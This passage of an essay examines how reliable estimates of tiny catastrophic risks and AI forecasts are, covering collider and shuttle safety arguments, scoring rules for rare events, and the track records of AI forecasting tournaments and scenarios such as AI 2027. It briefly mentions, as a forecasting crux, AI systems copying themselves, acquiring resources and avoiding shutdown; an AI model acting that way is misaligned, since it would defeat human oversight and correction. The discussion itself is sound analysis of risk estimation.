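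Making the model's figure smaller would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With 10⁻⁴⁰ in place of 1 in a billion, the total in the example is still 1 in 100,000, because it depends almost entirely on how likely the model is to be flawed and how likely a disaster is if it is flawed.

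| Risk if the model is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their own example for the chance of disaster if the reassuring argument fails, and they admit that this quantity is the hardest to estimate. People can trust some tiny probabilities because the outcome would be unlikely even if the reasoning behind them were wrong. Someone who has misread the rules of a lottery may have the odds wrong, but any single ticket is still very unlikely to win. With a new technology, nobody knows how bad things could be if the reassuring argument fails.

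The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate, because researchers have counted mistakes. According to one analysis, journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and would retract an estimated 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Most slips don't overturn a conclusion, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is generous to a single complicated paper.

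Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated the chance that it would create a particle able to convert the planet into "strange matter". Their argument had about 30 steps and put the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one.

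The argument did contain a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence that natural high-energy collisions are harmless, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that such a collision had destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they calculated that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. A flaw in a safety argument is a reason to be less sure of safety, but it is not evidence of danger.

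The best protection is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being harmed. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. In the example, adding an independent argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure cuts the total risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. The gain is much smaller if both arguments rely on the same doubtful physics.

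Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a 1 in a billion estimate should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that 1 in a million is right, the result is still about 1 in 10 million.

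The more serious danger is that people will use doubt about an argument to justify any number they like. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who is asked how likely a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano is in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's estimate is about 700 times too high.

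Ed wrongly assumes that a probability he doesn't know must be large. At 5% per half-century, Yellowstone would have a giant eruption about once every thousand years, but people have lived near it for much longer without seeing one. So the formula doesn't justify his assumption, because the risk is low even if the volcanologists' model is wrong.

### Near-certain doom and near-certain safety

Doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates, just as it raises very low ones. Yampolskiy, for example, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. If there is a 10% chance that his argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of doom if it is, the total is 0.9 × 99.99% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 92%. The chance of survival rises from 0.01% to about 8%, roughly 800 times as high.

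If the risk of doom is still the same 20% when the argument fails, even a 99% estimate of doom requires the argument to have less than about a 1 in 80 chance of being wrong. That would be unusually reliable for a long argument about machines that do not exist yet. Someone could defend 99.99% by claiming that doom is nearly certain even if the main argument fails, but they would need a separate argument for that claim.

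The same test applies to Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for an AI catastrophe by 2070. If there is a 1% chance that his reasons are mistaken, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if they are, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 500 times his figure. He could reply that the risk would be tiny even without his particular reasons, because an AI takeover is an extraordinary event. The disagreement would then be about what probability to start from before looking at any details, and the reference classes that Freitas-Groff tried gave starting probabilities that differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

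Estimates in the middle of the range are more robust. Suppose a staged estimate gives 5%, has a 30% chance of being badly wrong, and should be replaced by 20% if it is. The combined estimate is then 9.5%, nearly double the original. That difference matters, but it is small compared with the factors of 500 and 10,000 above. An argument about AI with a 30% chance of being badly wrong can still support an estimate of around 10%, but not an estimate of one in a million or 99.99%.

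### The space shuttle

Engineers have the same problem with new machines, but they eventually find out how often the machines fail. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers gave about 1 in 100, and NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

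NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate of about 1.5% (Big Think). The chance of at least two losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 1.1 million under the managers'. The two accidents were therefore enough to rule out the managers' figure.

Earlier rocket flights had already provided plenty of evidence against it. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful work might bring a mature rocket's failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned one "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

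Managers also misread the warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the booster rockets' rubber seals, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal failed in a test only when cut through a full radius, the managers called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, and nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others. Feynman compared the managers' confidence to that of a Russian roulette player who has survived the first shot.

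The engineers' estimates look good by comparison, but Feynman collected them after the accident, and even then they were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years to estimate what the risk had been. According to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, her result for the first flight was about 1 in 12. She found little improvement over the first 25 flights, so NASA should have expected to lose about two shuttles in that period. It lost one, Challenger, on the 25th flight.

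Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that, just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed study of the known risks would have shown. Similarly, a pioneering American study of nuclear power predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world has had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Two of the three had causes that the study did not cover.

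These are the best available measurements of argument error in practice, and factors of four or five are far smaller than the ten-thousandfold correction in the example. But the analysts in these cases had calculated fairly large risks. A calculated risk of 1 in 100 can be too low by at most a factor of 100, while one of 1 in a billion could be too low by a much larger factor. Engineers can also test the parts of shuttles and reactors separately.

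The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses the shuttle to argue that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of AI destroying humanity. It is hard to see how anyone could show that AI meets this standard. For example, if the risk is 1 in 100 when the safety argument is flawed, the chance that the argument is flawed can be no more than 1 in 100,000.

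### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start nuclear fusion. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere. Retellings often include a probability of three in a million, which would be one of the first numerical estimates of an existential risk.

But the number seems to have started as a limit on acceptable risk. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. A reader of the nuclear history blog Restricted Data recalls a version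 from a book by Daniel Ellsberg in which three in a million was the theorists' estimate of the risk rather than the maximum acceptable risk.

In a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away. They chose the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure of a quantity, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster than the reaction produced it. They gave no probability. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was highly desirable.

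The evidence was even weaker before the test. Nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so ignition "could not be deemed impossible", as Physics Today puts it. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, was nevertheless certain that it was impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required extrapolating further from known facts.

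In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed that Bethe was right: neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons. Since the danger never existed, any honest probability in 1945 measured how much the physicists might have overlooked. The test couldn't show what that probability should have been, because a safe outcome was almost certain whether the chance of disaster was zero or three in a million.

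A later test is better evidence of how fallible the physicists were. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, predicted that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Excellent physicists working on a dangerous device could therefore leave out an important reaction, and anyone who in 1945 had put the chance of such an omission below 1 in 1,000 would have been too confident.

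There is still good reason to trust the ignition argument more than the Castle Bravo prediction. The bomb designers were trying to predict the yield as accurately as possible, so any omission could make their prediction wrong. The ignition report used a deliberately pessimistic bound, so an omission would have mattered only if it was large enough to use up the margin. Even so, before an underwater atomic test in 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman warned that no one has enough imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory".

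### Whether anyone can measure skill on rare events

Arguments may not be able to establish tiny probabilities, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as a one-in-a-million event.

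G is wrong by a factor of 10,000 on the kind of event that matters here, so F is clearly better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting a better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

These rough figures leave out constant factors. More importantly, they assume that F and G answer different questions. F might then score worse just because more of its questions had surprising outcomes, and it takes an enormous number of questions for that luck to even out. If both answer the same questions, they face the same outcomes. They get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, so their scores can differ only on the rest.

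| How F and G are compared | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as in the essay | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

The figure of 1,000 comes from the mean and variance of the difference between F's and G's logarithmic scores. On questions below 1%, F's score is better by 0.0025 per question on average, and the variance of the difference is also about 0.0025 per question. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, its expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of questions is 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025², or about 1,080.

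A tournament that gave everyone the same thousand unlikely events could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody could do this is too strong. Detection doesn't even require comparing forecasters. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that is evidence against the 1%, because the chance of seeing none would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if the estimates were right.

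Their conclusion holds up much better for smaller probabilities. Telling a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million takes about 300,000 comparable cases. The chance of the outcome never occurring in that many cases is 5% at the higher rate and 74% at the lower one. Insurers and airlines have that much data, but nobody has even 300 comparable cases in which a new technology could have caused human extinction.

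Existing track records provide little evidence about forecasts of rare events. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous had more than 400 questions over four years, but the organizers chose events that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely.

A forecasting website could better test forecasts of 1% by collecting many of them, although the evidence would accumulate slowly. If a perfectly calibrated crowd made 500 such forecasts, we would expect five of the events to happen, but two or nine could easily happen instead. A sample of that size would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 1% from 5%, but not from 0.5%.

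Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published results from its work on better methods yet. A forum comment on that work, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests measuring how well each person handles small probabilities in general, then giving more weight to the tournament forecasts of those who do it well.

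### What scoring rules reward at the extremes

A skilled forecaster might not bother to estimate rare events carefully. If the true probability of an event is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1% loses only 0.0001 points on the Brier score on average, and the loss is the same if the two probabilities are swapped. Because a hundredfold error in either direction barely affects the score, a forecaster who wants to win will spend the time on a question like a close election instead.

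The logarithmic score penalizes these errors more, and unequally. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 loses about 0.01 points on average, while the opposite error loses about 0.04. AI as Normal Technology argues that forecasters who are unsure of a risk should therefore report the high end of their range, which would inflate published estimates of the risk from AI.

This is only partly right. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 1 in 1,000, almost all of which comes from the 10% chance of the higher risk. That is a thousand times the median, so it may look inflated, but reporting anything higher would make the expected score worse.

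Because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a study of forecasts about Covid-19 policies, this method worked as well as ordinary scoring. The method depends on working out the right answer being the best way to predict what others will say. Now that the tournament's results are public, anyone in a future round could repeat the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI and expect a good score. The forecasts might then agree more closely without anyone learning more about the risk.

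### Near misses and smaller disasters

A very low estimate can be tested without waiting for the disaster. Feynman pointed out that if the chance of failure is really 1 in 100,000, test flights will show only successes, but if it is much higher, they will also show troubles and near failures. The eroded seals were such a sign. In 1988 another shuttle came back with severe damage to its heat shield, the part whose failure later destroyed Columbia. A third loss would have raised the failure rate to 2.2%.

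The same approach can work for AI if people say in advance what would change their minds. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI risk or very skeptical of it. The skeptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They put the chance of that finding at about 1%. Nobody can check the 0.1% before 2100, but the forecast about the evaluator can be checked by 2030.

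But the method had limited power. The worried group put the risk at 25%, and even answering the most useful question about the years to 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of catastrophes on smaller, more common disasters of the same type. For terrorism, for example, researchers have compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they get deadlier. titotal extrapolated this pattern to an attack that kills everyone on Earth and got a 3 in a billion chance of one over the next 50 years.

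titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover attacks up to a few thousand deaths, about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. If the line bends down only slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. It could also be far too low, because someone trying to kill billions would not use the bombs and guns that produced the data. Thirteen thousand cases are an excellent guide to the chance of an attack that kills a hundred people. They are a poor guide to extinction, and the record of deaths caused by AI is much thinner.

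### Taleb and Tetlock on tail risks

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has spent much of his career arguing that people underestimate rare, enormous events. In 2022 he and several colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, Taleb's group objects that short-term tournaments provide no information about these events, known as tail risks. The group recommends studying them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a thousand years.

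Their case is strongest for harms with fat tails, where very large losses are rare but not nearly as rare as a bell curve implies. Suppose a type of disaster has a 10% chance of killing more than 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than 10,000, with the chance continuing to fall tenfold for each tenfold rise in the death toll. Each tenfold step then adds the same amount to the expected number of deaths. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on the 10% question and still not know whether the pattern continues to a billion deaths, where much of the expected harm may lie. A yes-or-no question about whether a war will start also leaves out how many people it would kill.

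Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that superforecasting was never meant for risks like extinction. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, such as whether a government would fall within the year, and the winning team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. The method can be useful for such questions even if it isn't useful for extinction. Most importantly for AI, they also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody knows how rare an event has to be before that happens, because no one has tested superforecasters on tail risks.

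Taleb's group wants strong precautions against threats that could spread and destroy whole systems, but it accepts that some warnings are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues argue that deciding which warnings are frivolous depends on an unstated judgment of probability. Without that judgment, anybody with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Extreme value theory can describe how bad a fat-tailed risk might get, but it does not determine whether a new technology poses such a risk.

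They describe the choice as a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of the events on ordinary tournament questions have to accept false alarms on 50% of the occasions when nothing happens, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting reduces false alarms, but someone still has to decide how many are tolerable.

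The trade-off gets much worse for rare events. If superforecasters somehow kept all their skill on dangers that come true one time in 1,000, catching 84% of them would mean about 600 false alarms for every correct one. Taleb would accept that if each alarm led only to a minor precaution and the one real danger could kill everyone. If each alarm meant giving up a useful technology, even a very cautious society would need to distinguish more likely dangers from less likely ones, in a range of probabilities where nobody has yet shown any skill.

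## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Many forecasts about AI progress can already be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, some with deadlines only two or three years away. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts of the tournament's 169 participants.

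### The tournament's first results

Both superforecasters and experts expected too little of AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
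| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are weak evidence about whether the experts or the superforecasters forecast AI better. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they amount to little more than one surprise. If they were independent, the experts' figures would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' figures do.

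Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters' median for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, but both groups of experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field, which makes forecasts more accurate only when the field does move quickly.

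Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two computer rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The median of all participants' answers was more accurate than a typical participant's answer by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median can't remove an error that most people share, such as underestimating AI progress.

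The institute had hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

The data could still be too noisy to show a real connection between skill and worry. If the true correlation were 0.3 but luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, the correlation in the data would be only about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), and a study of 169 people would have roughly an even chance of missing it. The next batch of questions has a 2030 deadline. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

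### A forecast that was wrong and will score well

In August and September 2025, AI experts in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical questions in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

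AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within fifteen months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. A computer can check both proofs line by line.

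The experts' forecasts for 2030 had varied widely, with a quarter of them giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less. Those with low forecasts often pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or argued that AI would need an entirely new design to have deep mathematical ideas. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. A different company solved it first, about 20 months after he spoke, but his statement predicted the date far better than the base rate did.

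Even so, the LEAP question will resolve as "no" for 2027. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Neither proof can complete the two-year wait before late 2028.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because of the waiting period. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The table gives Brier scores for his forecasts and the median expert's, first as if the 2026 proofs settled the question and then under the formal rules.

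| Forecast | Score if the proofs count | Score under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.64 if recognized in time, 0.04 if not |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.36 | 0.36 if recognized in time, 0.16 if not |

For 2027, the choice of rule reverses the ranking. Mayland was answering the formal question, so it would be unfair to mark him down for the proofs. The experts' 10% is harder to defend, because it is far too high for someone who had read the rules, and on the other reading it is low for something that happened with more than a year to spare. Some experts probably answered one question and some the other, in which case their median is not a forecast of either.

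The 2030 result now depends mainly on journals and committees. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in mid-2027, the two-year wait will end by mid-2029, leaving 18 months for the institute to recognize it. The institute took seven years to recognize the one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the path from the Riemann announcement to rigorous human understanding as "undoubtedly" arduous and defends the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluations. If the answer in 2030 is "no", the people who most underestimated AI would get the best forecasting scores.

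Question writers tend to choose formal criteria, such as the date of an award, because they prevent arguments later. But a forecaster's score may then depend more on when an institution acts than on the technology. Question writers can fix this by asking separately about the date of the award and the date of a proof that experts or a computer have checked.

Like LEAP's forecasters, those on the website Metaculus were surprised. As of June 2026, their median date for an AI working alone to first solve a Millennium problem was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required publication in a journal (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just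 before the proof appeared. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

The developers were surprised too. OpenAI had its model try all six open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown told reporters (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

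After the Riemann proof, traders raised the chance that somebody would settle another Millennium Prize problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. A single piece of related news had changed the odds more than nineteenfold. Mowshowitz thought the new price was an overreaction, though he also thought the old one had been too low.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

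People who already expected rapid progress have been better at forecasting results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed answers from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought the chance of this leading to something as bad as extinction was above 10%.

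| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
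| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of the ranges contained the true value, close to the intended 80% and far better than the students' ranges in the classic experiments. However, fewer than 40% of respondents gave a usable range, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest.

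The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and later ones were somewhat too high.

The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion, while actual revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Trend extrapolation, which nobody in the tournament could beat, would also have done badly on revenue.

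Survey respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", and it did. They had doubted that a model could give amateurs meaningful help with such weapons. The higher rating means that OpenAI thinks its models could give such help, though that is still far short of an attack.

As in the tournament, respondents' accuracy showed no clear link to their broader beliefs about AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

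LEAP's experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% (Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was probably too low, but GPT-5.2 had not necessarily reached the level they forecast for 2030.

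In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI models would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The best result would reach the experts' median forecast if it rose another 10% in the almost eight months left in the year.

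Leaders of AI companies have instead overestimated progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, quotes Elon Musk's December 2024 prediction that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. No such system existed by then. Someone who always expects the fastest progress would have been right about AI's results on the Mathematical Olympiad but wrong about Musk's prediction, so experts' repeated underestimates don't justify believing every bold forecast.

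### Biological anchors

Before these surveys, the most influential forecast of advanced AI was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms and how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount. She then estimated the year in which falling hardware prices and rising budgets would make the remaining computation affordable.

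For the first part, Cotra used estimates from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, to grow up, then learning to be an adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹. These two "anchors" are 17 orders of magnitude apart. She gave them weights of 5% and 10%, and put most of the remaining weight on estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network as capable as a brain might need.

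Her median date was 2052. An input that uncertain can still give a date within a few decades because the computation people can afford grows exponentially. Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three. Together, those trends multiply the effective computation a fixed budget buys by ten in roughly four years, so an error of a factor of 1,000 in the anchor moves the date by about 12 years.

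Under the same arithmetic, the date is very sensitive to the assumed rates. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation a language model needs for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. With that figure in place of Cotra's, an order of magnitude takes about 1.7 years, and a gap of nine orders of magnitude closes in about 16 years instead of 37. The rate of algorithmic progress mattered at least as much as the brain and evolution, which readers mostly argued about.

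Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. In his view, the amount of computation evolution used is almost no guide to how much a different kind of algorithm needs. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was useful for setting bounds on the date, though it didn't pinpoint it. This is a reasonable defence of the method, which gave people a reason to take the coming decades seriously when many thought AI was centuries away, but it does little to justify quoting a specific year such as 2052.

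In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that models might learn long tasks without training on equally long ones. The first change concerns the definition of the target and the second concerns how training works, so more research on the brain's computing power would not have revealed either. She later came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so even an excellent short-term forecaster could change her long-term estimate by 12 years in two years.

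### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might take over its own development within about two years. Its predictions are unusually detailed, so readers can check them as events unfold. In mid-2026, the group itself estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

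That is a good result for such a bold forecast, but the authors chose the measures and graded themselves. They also counted some clear misses, including the scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would begin a drive to merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026. Their largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had grown much less than they predicted, according to the poll they had chosen to measure it.

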